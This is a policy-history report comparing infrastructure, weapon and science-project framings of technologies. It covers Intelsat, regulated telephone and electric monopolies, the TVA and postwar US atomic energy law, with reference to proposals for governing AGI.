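# How framing a technology as infrastructure, a weapon or a science project shapes the institutions that govern it

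## The three framings and the questions every institution must answer

In 1961, US government departments disagreed about who should own a planned worldwide network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Department of Defense preferred a private owner because it feared that legislation for a public one would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign powers, and the Department of Justice wanted it because it worried about monopoly.

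All of them had the same satellites in mind. A satellite could carry telephone calls for paying customers, carry messages for an army, or show the developing world which superpower was ahead, and the best owner depended on which of these uses seemed most important.

Other powerful technologies have also needed someone to own, fund and oversee them, and arguments about who that should be often start from a comparison. The technology is likened to infrastructure, such as the telephone network; to a weapon, such as the atomic bomb; or to a scientific project, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments share. People now make these comparisons for artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. *Open Global Investment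 as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares a "Manhattan project" for AGI, named after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, with a "CERN for AGI" and an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that came to own the satellite network. Bostrom's own proposal would leave the work with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, and open their shares to investors everywhere.

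### Framing, reframing and institution

A framing is a shared view of what kind of thing a technology is, which makes some problems and remedies look natural and others odd. Communication scholars use the word in a closely related sense. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says that to frame a subject is to select some of its features and make them prominent, so that an audience leans towards one account of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what would put it right. His example is American news during the Cold War, which described certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause and as aggressors, and American support for the other side as the solution.

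Entman also describes an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1984. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain programme. When the researchers instead described that programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it.

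That is a large effect for a change of wording, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. The subjects read only one version of a hypothetical question, while governments take months or years to decide who will own a technology, with budgets at stake and opponents who keep describing it the other way.

Entman's remarks on omission are more directly relevant to institutions. A frame directs attention away from some things by directing it towards others, and he thinks what it leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. Someone who thinks of a technology as a weapon will ask how to keep it from the enemy, and may never ask what price would be fair.

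A reframing is a change in the framing of a technology that already has institutions. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how this can happen, following the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. A small circle of officials and interest groups often controls a policy for decades, partly by presenting the subject as technical or dull so that outsiders stay away. Groups outside the circle can promote a different image of the subject, and they can take it to another venue, such as a court or a legislative committee, where that image may be better received. If they succeed, new participants arrive and the old arrangement can collapse quickly.

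Cairney points out that Baumgartner and Jones use one term, "policy monopoly", for both the dominant image and the arrangement that protects it. A single term is convenient for describing a stable policy, in which the two support each other, but anyone who wants to know which came first needs to define the framing and the institution separately.

Reframing can happen without an argument. *Frame Reflection*, a 1994 book by Donald Schön and a colleague, describes deliberate reframing, in which the parties to a stubborn controversy examine their own starting assumptions in open debate. The colleague's later article, *Primary and secondary reframing*, adds a second kind, in which activities pass from one policy domain to another and the move itself changes the mission. If a government gave a civilian research programme to its defence ministry simply because the ministry had money, people might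 come to see the research as military without anyone having argued that it was.

An institution here means the lasting rules that determine who owns a technology, who pays for it, who makes decisions about it and who checks those decisions. Intelsat's voting rules are part of an institution, but its satellites are not.

### Three ideal types

The three framings are what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, simplified pure forms that real cases resemble to varying degrees. Bostrom uses the term in the same sense to describe his own proposal.

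People who see a technology as infrastructure regard it as a service everyone needs. They typically worry that it will reach only the profitable customers, or that a single supplier will charge whatever it likes. President Kennedy took this view of satellites in *Letter to the Vice President* (1961), where he asked for a policy that would serve the growing communications needs of the United States and other nations, with particular attention to the Americas and to newly developing countries.

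The weapon framing presents a technology as a capability that a rival must not have, or at least must not have first, so people who adopt it worry about delay and theft. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984), the official Edward Welsh recalled that Kennedy's Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, had written seven weeks before Kennedy's letter that communications satellites gave "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR". Rusk's remark fits this framing because it judged success by the Soviet Union's position rather than by how many people had a working telephone. Where a technology starts out in private hands, this framing points towards nationalisation, the transfer of a private firm or industry to state ownership.

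The third framing treats a technology as a science project, which seeks knowledge that nobody can afford to seek alone. The main worry is cost, because the instruments are too expensive for one university or even one country, and separate programmes would duplicate each other. Governments can respond by pooling their money in a treaty organisation, a body that states create by treaty, with its own legal personality and governing council. Theft is rarely a concern. Bostrom notes that a "CERN for AGI" with staff from all over the world would struggle to stop espionage, a problem that fundamental physics does not have. Anyone who copied the CERN model without noticing this difference would also copy its openness.

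Many technologies fit more than one framing. Communications satellites, nuclear technology and AI are all dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists both the Manhattan Project and CERN among the nuclear models proposed for AI. The same area of physics has therefore supplied the standard examples for the weapon and science-project framings, even though the first leads to a secret national programme and the second to an open international laboratory, which are nearly opposite institutions.

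Hatz also reports the common objection that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Forethought starts from much the same observation. It argues that AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes rather than military or scientific ones, so people designing an international project should consider Intelsat alongside the Manhattan Project and CERN. This is a clear example of how a judgement about what a technology is mostly for leads to a judgement about which organisation to copy.

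### Six questions

The names of institutions are a poor guide to how they work, since a "corporation" may answer to a ministry and an "international organisation" may follow the wishes of its largest member. Six questions make them easier to compare:

1. Who owns the technology?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who decides about it?
4. Who checks the deciders?
5. Who may know how it works?
6. Who gets the benefits?

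The questions about ownership, payment, decisions and oversight follow from the definition of an institution. The list also includes knowledge and benefits because two institutions can have the same answers to the other questions and still treat outsiders very differently.

Someone other than the owner often decides what an organization does. Lockheed Martin and Boeing have private shareholders, and the American government typically holds no direct stake in such companies, yet Bostrom describes how much control it has over them. It is the main buyer of their military products, issues the security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners, and places its own employees in their plants. Company law can also separate profits from votes. Bostrom imagines an AGI company with three classes of shares, all of which carry a claim on the profits, but with one, ten or a thousand votes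 per share.

Oversight depends heavily on knowledge. Most members of Congress could not use their formal powers to question the Manhattan Project because they did not know it existed. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and they received very little information. Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt had died.

The benefits can also include knowledge. Intelsat's members received satellite service and a return on their investment and, according to Forethought, free access to the system's inventions and technical data. A European government that cared about its electronics industry might have valued the data more than the satellite service.

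The answers change over time, so each one needs a date. Intelsat, for example, began in 1964 as an organisation of governments and became privately owned in 2001.

Each framing suggests its own default answers. Those in the table are expectations for the historical cases to test. They are not findings.

| Question | Infrastructure: a service everyone needs | Weapon: a capability a rival must not have | Science project: knowledge nobody can afford to seek alone |
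|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | A company and its shareholders | The state | The participating governments together |
| Who pays? | Investors at first, then customers | Taxpayers, through the defence budget | Taxpayers of all the participating countries |
| Who decides? | Managers, within public rules on price and service | Political leaders and military officials | A council of governments, with advice from scientists |
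| Who checks the deciders? | A regulator and the courts | A few officials and legislators with clearance | The governments that pay, and other scientists |
| Who may know how it works? | The company, and the regulator in part | Only people with clearance | Anyone who reads the published results |
| Who gets the benefits? | Customers and shareholders | The state that holds it, as security | Researchers first, and later everybody |

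Some cells hold firmer expectations than others. It is hard to imagine a weapons programme that publishes all its results, but a state can run a telephone service well, so private ownership is a weak expectation for infrastructure. The 1961 disagreement was about private ownership, and it was the military department that favoured the private company.

### The claim and its rival

This report tests the claim that a framing narrows the options decision-makers consider. This is weaker than the claim that a framing determines the institution. Officials who see a technology as infrastructure may still argue bitterly over public or private ownership. But the weaker claim predicts that they will spend little time considering a secret military programme or a shared laboratory, even if one of those would have worked.

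Entman finds an example of this narrowing in the months before the 1991 Gulf War. American news coverage of Iraq offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions first with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame. Criticism that went beyond the two remedies was not newsworthy by the usual standards of journalism, so it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider other remedies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues similarly that AI policies based on analogies with instruments cannot deal with how AI systems act on society.

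Hatz's review complicates the claim, because she finds that comparing AI with nuclear history can widen the range of options by making ambitious proposals respectable. In the 1940s, serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, and a writer who suggests something equally drastic for AI can cite that precedent. A fair test therefore has to look for options that a framing adds as well as those it rules out.

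The rival explanation is that interests, bargaining power and the technology's own properties determine how it is governed, and that the framing is added afterwards to justify the result. In *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner uses each party's interests and power to explain why broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing ended up with different arrangements. He argues that several arrangements were workable but each suited some parties better than others, so the parties mostly fought over how to divide the gains, and stronger states got more of what they wanted.

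The technology's own properties can also constrain the choice. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, asked whether "technological imperatives" or political considerations shape an international body of this kind, and concluded that the interplay of the two produced Intelsat. Framing has no obvious place in either. Even Entman's work gives the rival explanation some support. He calls the frame of a news story "the imprint of power" because it records which interests competed to dominate the story, and he says that in the Iraq case American elites had already tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation. If so, the narrow coverage was partly a result of their agreement.

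The two explanations should leave different evidence. If framing narrows the options, the framing should appear in the record before the choice, and workable alternatives should be absent from early discussions rather than raised and rejected. Evidence that parties with similar interests and power built different institutions under different framings would also support this explanation. If the rival explanation is right, officials should have considered a wide range of alternatives, dropped those that lacked votes or money, and changed how they described the technology when their interests changed.

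Real testimony rarely fits just one explanation. Welsh, who drafted the Kennedy administration's satellite bill, told the COMSAT History Project 23 years later that his group abandoned government ownership knowing that Congress would never have passed it. In the same answer, he added that he thought private enterprise should handle anything it could handle in the public interest. The first reason is about votes in Congress, as the rival explanation would predict, and the second is a belief about what business should do.

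## Telephone and electricity as regulated private monopolies

By the time Welsh's group settled on a private satellite company, the United States had spent half a century running its telephones and most of its electricity through regulated private companies. Each company was a public utility, meaning that it supplied an essential service, usually as a monopoly, and had to serve all customers at prices a public body approved. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), a history of the American telephone system during the First World War, notes that nearly every other nation regarded the telephone as an extension of the mail and ran it through a postal ministry. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic therefore saw the telephone as a service but disagreed about who should own it.

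### Private property with public duties

American legislatures first had to establish that they could cap a private company's prices. The test case was *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which Munn, who owned a grain elevator in Chicago, argued that the state's maximum charge for storing grain deprived him of property without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press. The majority opinion borrowed a phrase from an English judge, Lord Chief Justice Hale, who had written two centuries earlier that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private.

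In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed *Munn*, upholding a New York law that capped grain elevator charges at five-eighths of a cent a bushel. The Court reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest grant the public a share in that use, and must accept control to that extent. According to the case-law archive OpenJurist, later courts relied on this passage more than any other in the ruling.

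The doctrine let legislatures regulate a business that they would otherwise have had to leave alone or buy. The framing made this possible, because a court that saw a grain elevator as ordinary private property would have struck down the price cap.

Wisconsin and New York put electric companies under state commissions in 1907, and by 1919 commissions in 45 states set telephone rates. Some of the pressure for regulation came from the industry. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, had asked for state regulation as early as 1898. A commission that protected his territory was better for him than the likely alternatives, which were rival companies with franchises from the same city council or a power station built by the city.

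### The case for a single network

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could, however they split the output. Local electricity is the usual example, because a second company would have to run its own wires down the same streets, and customers would pay for both sets.

Under regulated private monopoly, the state gives one company an exclusive territory, and in return the company agrees to serve everyone there and let a commission control its prices. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) reports that investor-owned companies under this arrangement serve three quarters of American electricity and gas customers today.

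The early telephone was less clearly a natural monopoly. Competition began in 1894, and annual growth in telephone connections rose from 6 percent to 20 percent. By 1902 more than half of all cities with over 5,000 people had competing telephone companies. By 1907 the Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), had only about half the market. Its bankers then installed a new president, Theodore Vail, who bought out rivals or agreed to divide territory with them. Vail defended the mergers by describing the telephone as a single "universal" system in which any subscriber could reach any other. AT&T also stopped opposing rate regulation, since customers who could no longer turn to a competitor would want some other protection.

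Janson and Yoo argue that Bell's return to dominance owed little to natural monopoly. Operators connected calls by hand, and AT&T's vice-president Nathan Kingsbury told Congress that an operator's arm could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive trunk lines between them. Figures from 1916 show that companies with more telephones spent more per telephone.

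This evidence rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which costs per customer always fall as a company grows, but not the version defined above. Large companies served large cities, where connecting a telephone cost more no matter which company did it, and two companies covering the same city might have cost even more. The 1916 figures compare companies in different places, so they don't show whether one company could serve a given city at lower cost than two.

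The Justice Department settled with AT&T in December 1913. In a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, the company promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying direct competitors, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson told his attorney general that it was "very gratifying" to see the company adjust to competitive conditions.

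Others have thought him naive. Remarks published for the letter's centenary by the FCC, the federal agency that now regulates telephone companies, describe it as a milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market. The promise also weakened, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. In 1914 the attorney general interpreted it to allow competing local exchanges to merge, and from 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents.

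Janson and Yoo reply by counting the telephone lines Bell bought. Purchases fell sharply after the settlement and stayed low until 1916. They rose in 1917 and peaked in 1918, when the federal government was running the network and ordering companies to merge. The settlement therefore seems to have worked for about three years. In 1921 Congress removed telephone mergers from antitrust review at the request of the independents, many of whom wanted to sell. By 1934 Bell had 80 percent of the market.

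The Communications Act of that year created the FCC and put interstate telephone service under it. The Act treated telephone companies as common carriers, businesses that must by law carry anyone's traffic on equal terms, a status that internet providers would later dispute. OpenJurist's *47 USC 201* requires them to provide service on reasonable request, to connect with other carriers when the commission orders it, and to keep their charges "just and reasonable". Congress saw the network as more than a service, and the Act's opening section gives national defence as one of its purposes, alongside nationwide service at reasonable charges.

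### How a commission sets a price

Prices under this system come out of a rate case. The company submits its costs, consumer groups often dispute them, and the commission decides which ones were prudent. It usually works from a "test year", a period of twelve months whose costs stand in for the years until the next case. The calculation is:

**allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)**

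Take an imaginary electric company:

1. The commission adds up what the company has invested in power lines, substations and other equipment, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid for. This total is the "rate base". Here it is $1 billion.
2. It chooses a return on that capital. The company borrowed half of the money at 6 percent, and the commission decides that the shareholders who supplied the other half should earn 10 percent. The average is 8 percent, or $80 million a year.
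3. It adds $200 million of operating costs, $40 million of depreciation and $30 million of taxes. Allowed revenue is $350 million.
4. It divides this by expected sales. If customers will use 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents.

The shareholders' 10 percent is the hardest number to determine because, unlike the interest rate on a loan, the return that would persuade people to hold a company's shares isn't written in a contract. Experts for the company and for consumers each estimate it with a financial model, and the commission has to choose a figure between their estimates.

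### The incentive to build too much

In this calculation, customers pay for fuel and wages at cost, and the company earns a profit only on its capital. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that if the allowed return is higher than the company's true cost of capital, the company gains by using more capital, even where another method would be cheaper.

Suppose the imaginary company's shareholders would accept a return of 8 percent, so that its capital costs 7 percent on average rather than 8. Demand is growing, and the company can either build a $100 million substation that will last 25 years or pay large customers $9 million a year to use less power at busy times. In its first year the substation costs $11 million ($7 million in financing and $4 million in depreciation), so paying the customers is cheaper. But the commission lets the company collect $12 million for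 the substation, which leaves an extra $1 million for shareholders, while the payments to customers would earn them nothing. The company therefore builds the substation, and customers pay $3 million more that year than they needed to.

In the general model, r is the cost of capital, s is the higher return the regulator allows, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the limit binds. An unregulated firm adds capital until the last unit earns r. Unless s equals r, a regulated firm keeps adding capital until the last unit earns only r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ), so it behaves as though capital were cheaper than it is.

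Early studies of real companies found mixed evidence for this effect. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared electric power plants and reported that the data "strongly confirmed" it. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, lists three more studies from the 1970s that agreed. But *Has the Averch-Johnson Effect Been Empirically Verified?*, written soon after several of these studies, modified one of their methods and found no bias towards capital. *Effectiveness of regulation in the electric utility industry* examined 90 private utilities and found the effect in fewer than half, most often among those under strict regulation. That pattern is compatible with the theory, because a company has no reason to get round a limit that does not constrain it.

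Dunkle Werner and Jarvis had much more data, covering four decades of rate cases. They estimate that over the past three decades commissions allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points higher than shareholders would have required. Each extra point went with a 3 to 4 percent increase in the capital a utility owned. They put the excess cost to consumers at about $7 billion a year, with estimates from $3 billion to $11 billion depending on how they model the cost of equity.

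Most of that money comes from the generous return itself, and relatively little from the unnecessary equipment. The paper also warns that other problems, such as permitting barriers, push utilities to invest too little, so it does not claim the grid as a whole is too large. Averch and Johnson seem to have been right about the incentive, but the bigger problem for customers is that commissions set the return too high.

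### A wartime takeover and a permanent public company

The United States departed from regulated private monopoly twice in fifteen years. In 1918 the federal government took control of the telephone network, citing the war. In 1933 it created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned company, to bring cheap electricity to a poor region.

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had wanted the government to own the telephone network long before the war, and in January 1914 he sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages in favour of it. In January 1918 Representative James Aswell introduced a bill for permanent government operation, which died in committee. That summer Aswell sponsored another bill, this time for government control that would end with the war. Burleson now argued that government control would keep spies from getting messages and prevent a paralysing strike,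 and the House passed the bill by 222 votes to 4.

The wartime framing was not the only difference between the two bills. The second was also temporary, and it had a letter of support from the president, which Janson and Yoo consider pivotal. Burleson already wanted the powers, and the war gave him a better argument for them, as the rival explanation predicts. But that argument mattered to many members of Congress, who had refused the same powers when they were proposed in peacetime terms.

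The takeover raised prices. Burleson introduced an installation fee of $5 to $15, which he cut to $3.50 after the armistice, then raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and local rates as well. The increases came to roughly $50 million. Customers had expected lower prices, since the government did not need a profit. AT&T's wage bill had risen steeply during the war and copper had doubled in price, so private managers would probably have wanted increases too, but they would have had to ask the state commissions, and Burleson did not. Ten states won injunctions against some of the local increases, but the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions in June 1919.

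The telephone industry kept much of its control after the government takeover. Shareholders still owned the network, and the government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of eight dollars a share. Burleson had expected Vail to be an autocrat but came to treat him as a confidential adviser. From January 1919, a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. Burleson, who disliked competition as much as Vail did, approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies.

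The war also limited how long government control could last. Burleson (1918), in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, was still citing the wartime resolution as his authority eighteen days after the armistice, but that justification was weakening. At hearings in 1919, AT&T, the independents, the state regulators and the main employees' association all asked for the return of private control. It returned on 31 July, exactly a year after the takeover began. Several of the changes made under government control remained, including the mergers and AT&T's installation charge.

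The TVA also had military origins. During the war the government began building a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power nitrate plants for making explosives, but the war ended before the dam was finished. Congress spent the 1920s arguing over what to do with it. Presidents Coolidge and Hoover each vetoed a bill for public operation, and a third attempt succeeded only after Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933. At the time, about nine in ten American farms had no electricity.

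The Tennessee Valley Authority Act set up a federal corporation under three directors, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It required them to sell power mainly for the benefit of households and farms, at the lowest possible rates, and to give preference to cities and cooperatives over private companies. The TVA's first household customers paid three cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 and less after that, when the national average was above five cents. Private companies objected that comparing their rates with the TVA's was unfair, because the TVA had cheap federal capital and lower taxes.

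The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was presented to voters as a public service, but the legal case for selling its electricity drew on national defence. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the Supreme Court let the TVA sell electricity from the Muscle Shoals dam partly because Congress had authorised the dam under its war powers.

The TVA has no expiry date and still operates, probably as much because of what it owned as because of how it was framed. It built or bought its own dams and lines, and in 1939 it and local public agencies bought the region's main private electric company for more than $78 million. Burleson, by contrast, had borrowed a working network from owners who could ask for it back.

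| Question | Bell System under the 1934 Act | Federal control, 1918–19 | TVA, from 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | AT&T's shareholders, for the most part | The same private shareholders | The federal government |
| Who pays? | Investors, then customers | Customers, with the Treasury covering losses | The Treasury at first, then customers |
| Who decides? | AT&T's managers | The postmaster general and industry executives | Three directors |
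| Who checks the deciders? | The FCC, state commissions and courts | Congress and the courts | The president, Congress and the courts |
| Who may know how it works? | The company, and regulators in part | The companies and the Post Office | The TVA, which reports to Congress |
| Who gets the benefits? | Customers and shareholders | Shareholders, and the government as a wartime user | Households, farms and towns in the region |
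| How long did it last? | Until 1984 | One year | Still operating |

### Regulatory capture and the end of the Bell System

Burleson's friendship with Vail is an early example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. Capture can happen without bribery, because a commission with a small staff depends on the company for most of its information, and its members may hope to work in the industry later.

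Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find three signs that today's commissions are not pushing very hard. Allowed returns rise quickly when interest rates go up but fall slowly when they go down, partly because companies delay the next rate case while the old return suits them. Commissions also tend to round the return to a whole number, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars. Finally, they allow lower returns in fully litigated cases, though Dunkle Werner and Jarvis treat this finding only as a correlation. None of the three signs proves capture, because overworked officials without much financial training might behave the same way.

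The challenge to the Bell System came from new technology and a different part of the government. Few people questioned the telephone's status as a natural monopoly until the late 1960s. By then microwave radio could carry long-distance calls without a cable, and in 1969 the FCC allowed a small company, MCI, to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. MCI still needed Bell's local wires to reach most customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of using its control of local networks to obstruct rivals in long-distance service and equipment.

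In 1981 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T because the armed forces relied on a single, centrally managed network. As with satellites twenty years earlier, the military preferred a private company, while antitrust lawyers worried about monopoly.

This time the antitrust lawyers broke up AT&T. Under a 1982 settlement, the company gave up its 22 local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, and these became seven regional groups. AT&T kept its long-distance business, factories and most of its research laboratories. Long-distance callers could now choose between competing companies, but the regional companies remained regulated monopolies because a second set of wires to every house still looked wasteful.

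## Atomic energy, from military programme to licensed industry

Atomic energy began in the United States as an army programme, and Congress made it a government monopoly after the war. In the 1950s, reactors became a possible source of heat for American electric companies' turbines, but the monopoly at first legally prevented the companies from building them.

In 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. The split releases energy and usually two more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A controlled chain reaction produces steady heat, and an uncontrolled one produces an explosion. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), an official Department of Energy history, describes how Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about both possibilities in 1939. Roosevelt approved research because he could not risk Hitler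 being the only one with an atomic bomb.

Roosevelt therefore saw uranium as a weapon from the beginning, but the army did not take charge of the work until almost three years later. A committee of civilians and officers, led by the director of the National Bureau of Standards, started the work, and a civilian agency for wartime research then took over. The army came in during 1942, when the scientists needed factories. Uranium was still framed as a weapon, so the size of the construction job better explains why the army took command.

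### The Manhattan Project

The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge of it that September. He answered to a small Military Policy Committee and to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who answered to the president.

Most of the people under Groves were civilians. The government owned his plants, and private contractors ran them for a fee. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, and charged its costs plus one dollar. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.

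Gosling puts the peak workforce at about 130,000 and compares the whole operation in size to the American automobile industry. The total cost depends on the end date used. A table in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, taken from an official history of the project's successor agency, comes to $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945. Groves's figure, quoted by Pry (2010) in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, is $2.19 billion up to the end of 1946. Los Alamos accounts for only 4 percent of the Brookings total, and more than four-fifths went to Hanford and to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium.

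The budget for factories of that size is hard to hide. At first Groves drew on money the War Department already had, but by 1944 he needed new funds from Congress. Stimson, the army's chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrator Vannevar Bush met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the two party leaders there. They also briefed four senators. According to Pry, these seven legislators helped the army conceal its requests inside other items, chiefly "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". The War Department told Rayburn in advance where the money would appear in the bill, and he and his colleagues asked a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question it.

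In Groves's later account, the three House leaders heard about the project's costs, schedule, science and place in the war plans. That is more than the "very little" Bostrom says congressional leaders received, though Groves had a reason to stress how fully they had agreed. Either way, the leaders could not check what they heard.

Patterson (1945) warned Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that other members of Congress were growing restless. Constituents had told them about a mysterious project with 120,000 workers, and there were rumours of great waste. A committee under Senator Harry Truman had wanted to visit Hanford, and the War Department had refused. Now Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, was threatening an investigation.

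Patterson, Stimson's under secretary, met Engel and two other congressmen. He would not tell them about the work, and said he did not know the nature of the project himself. He asked them to trust the people in charge, saying that Bush backed the project and some of the country's most capable companies were running it. Engel still had some leverage because the House was due to debate a spending report that Wednesday. Patterson recommended showing him roughly what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, and suggested that two senators and two congressmen visit the main sites. Congress could press the army about waste, but most members knew too little to ask whether the country should build the bomb at all.

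Groves also restricted knowledge inside the project by dividing the work into compartments, so that each group knew little beyond its own task. Managers told workers at Oak Ridge not to discuss their jobs with one another or with their families. Soviet spies got in anyway, and Pry notes that they helped Moscow start its own crash programme.

### Two bills for peacetime

Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer". The war ended four months later, and Congress had to decide who would maintain that lead in peacetime.

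A committee that Stimson had appointed already had a draft law, which reached Congress in October 1945 as the May-Johnson bill. It proposed a commission of nine members with a strong military presence and sweeping powers over research. As Gosling recounts, Groves and Bush testified for the bill, but many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories opposed it. They had accepted military control during the war but now wanted to exchange ideas freely again. They also objected to the bill's penalties for security breaches, ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

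The scientists' campaign in Washington slowed the bill, and President Truman withdrew his support for it. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute with full-time civilian commissioners, who would also have custody of the weapons. Groves complained that its security provisions were weak and that the armed forces had too small a role. After months of hearings and amendments, Truman signed McMahon's version on 1 August 1946.

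Neither bill would have left atomic energy to private companies. This fits the claim that a framing narrows the options, because officials and scientists fought hard over which public body should be in charge but hardly argued over whether control should be public. However, the government already owned every plant, and there were no working power stations for companies to seek control of. The options might have been just as narrow if everyone had thought of the atom as a future source of electricity.

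The scientists won civilian control, but the new law had harsher secrecy provisions than the bill they had fought. In February 1946, while the Senate was working on McMahon's bill, newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. Under the final Act, anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

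With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the U.S. Congress replaced Groves's organisation with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The armed forces could still object through a Military Liaison Committee of army and navy representatives, which could refer any decision it disliked to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could then take the matter to the president. The AEC made the bombs, but the president had to approve production at least once a year and could order the commission to hand weapons over to the forces.

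The AEC also owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a weapon. It could hire contractors to run these plants, so the wartime arrangement with companies such as DuPont could continue. Private owners could keep uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was mined.

In principle, companies could apply for licences to use atomic energy. Before issuing one, the AEC had to send Congress, through the president, a report on the proposed use and its likely social and economic effects, and then wait ninety days. But the same section of the Act ruled out licences for any activity that produced fissionable material, even incidentally. Because a uranium reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, a company could not get a licence for an ordinary nuclear power station, even if Congress supported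 the proposal.

The Act's control of information went further still. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Data stayed in the category unless the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. This made the data secret by default, whereas an official normally has to decide to classify a document. On the Act's wording, the rule applied even to a chemist in a private laboratory who had never seen a government paper. Pry traces the principle that nuclear research is "born classified" to General Groves, and McMahon's Act made that rule permanent even though it removed him.

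The Act also took rights from inventors. It revoked patents on weapons, with compensation, and prohibited new ones. For civilian inventions, the AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" and let its licensees use the invention for a reasonable royalty. The Supreme Court had used nearly the same words about grain elevators seventy years earlier in *Munn v. Illinois*. Congress had put the doctrine behind public utilities into a law about a weapon before any atomic industry existed.

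The Act made oversight more regular by setting up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives, no more than five of each from the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could hire experts and summon witnesses. This was a large improvement on the position of the seven leaders of 1944, who had depended on whatever Stimson chose to tell them. Everyone outside the committee still had to take a great deal on trust. Congress could even approve spending that the AEC accounted for only by its own certificate.

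### The break with Britain

British scientists made important theoretical contributions early in the war, and Britain later sent people to every Manhattan Project site. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a private note at Hyde Park, New York, promising to continue joint research in certain areas. According to Gosling, Bush learned of the note only some days later, when Roosevelt asked him for a briefing.

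The 1946 Act prohibited exchanges with any other nation on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred the AEC from giving fissionable material to a foreign government. A treaty or agreement could override these rules only if the Senate or Congress approved it and the United States made it after the Act became law. The Hyde Park note met neither condition. Because the wartime project was secret, most members of Congress had never heard of the note and wrote the law without knowing what the president had promised.

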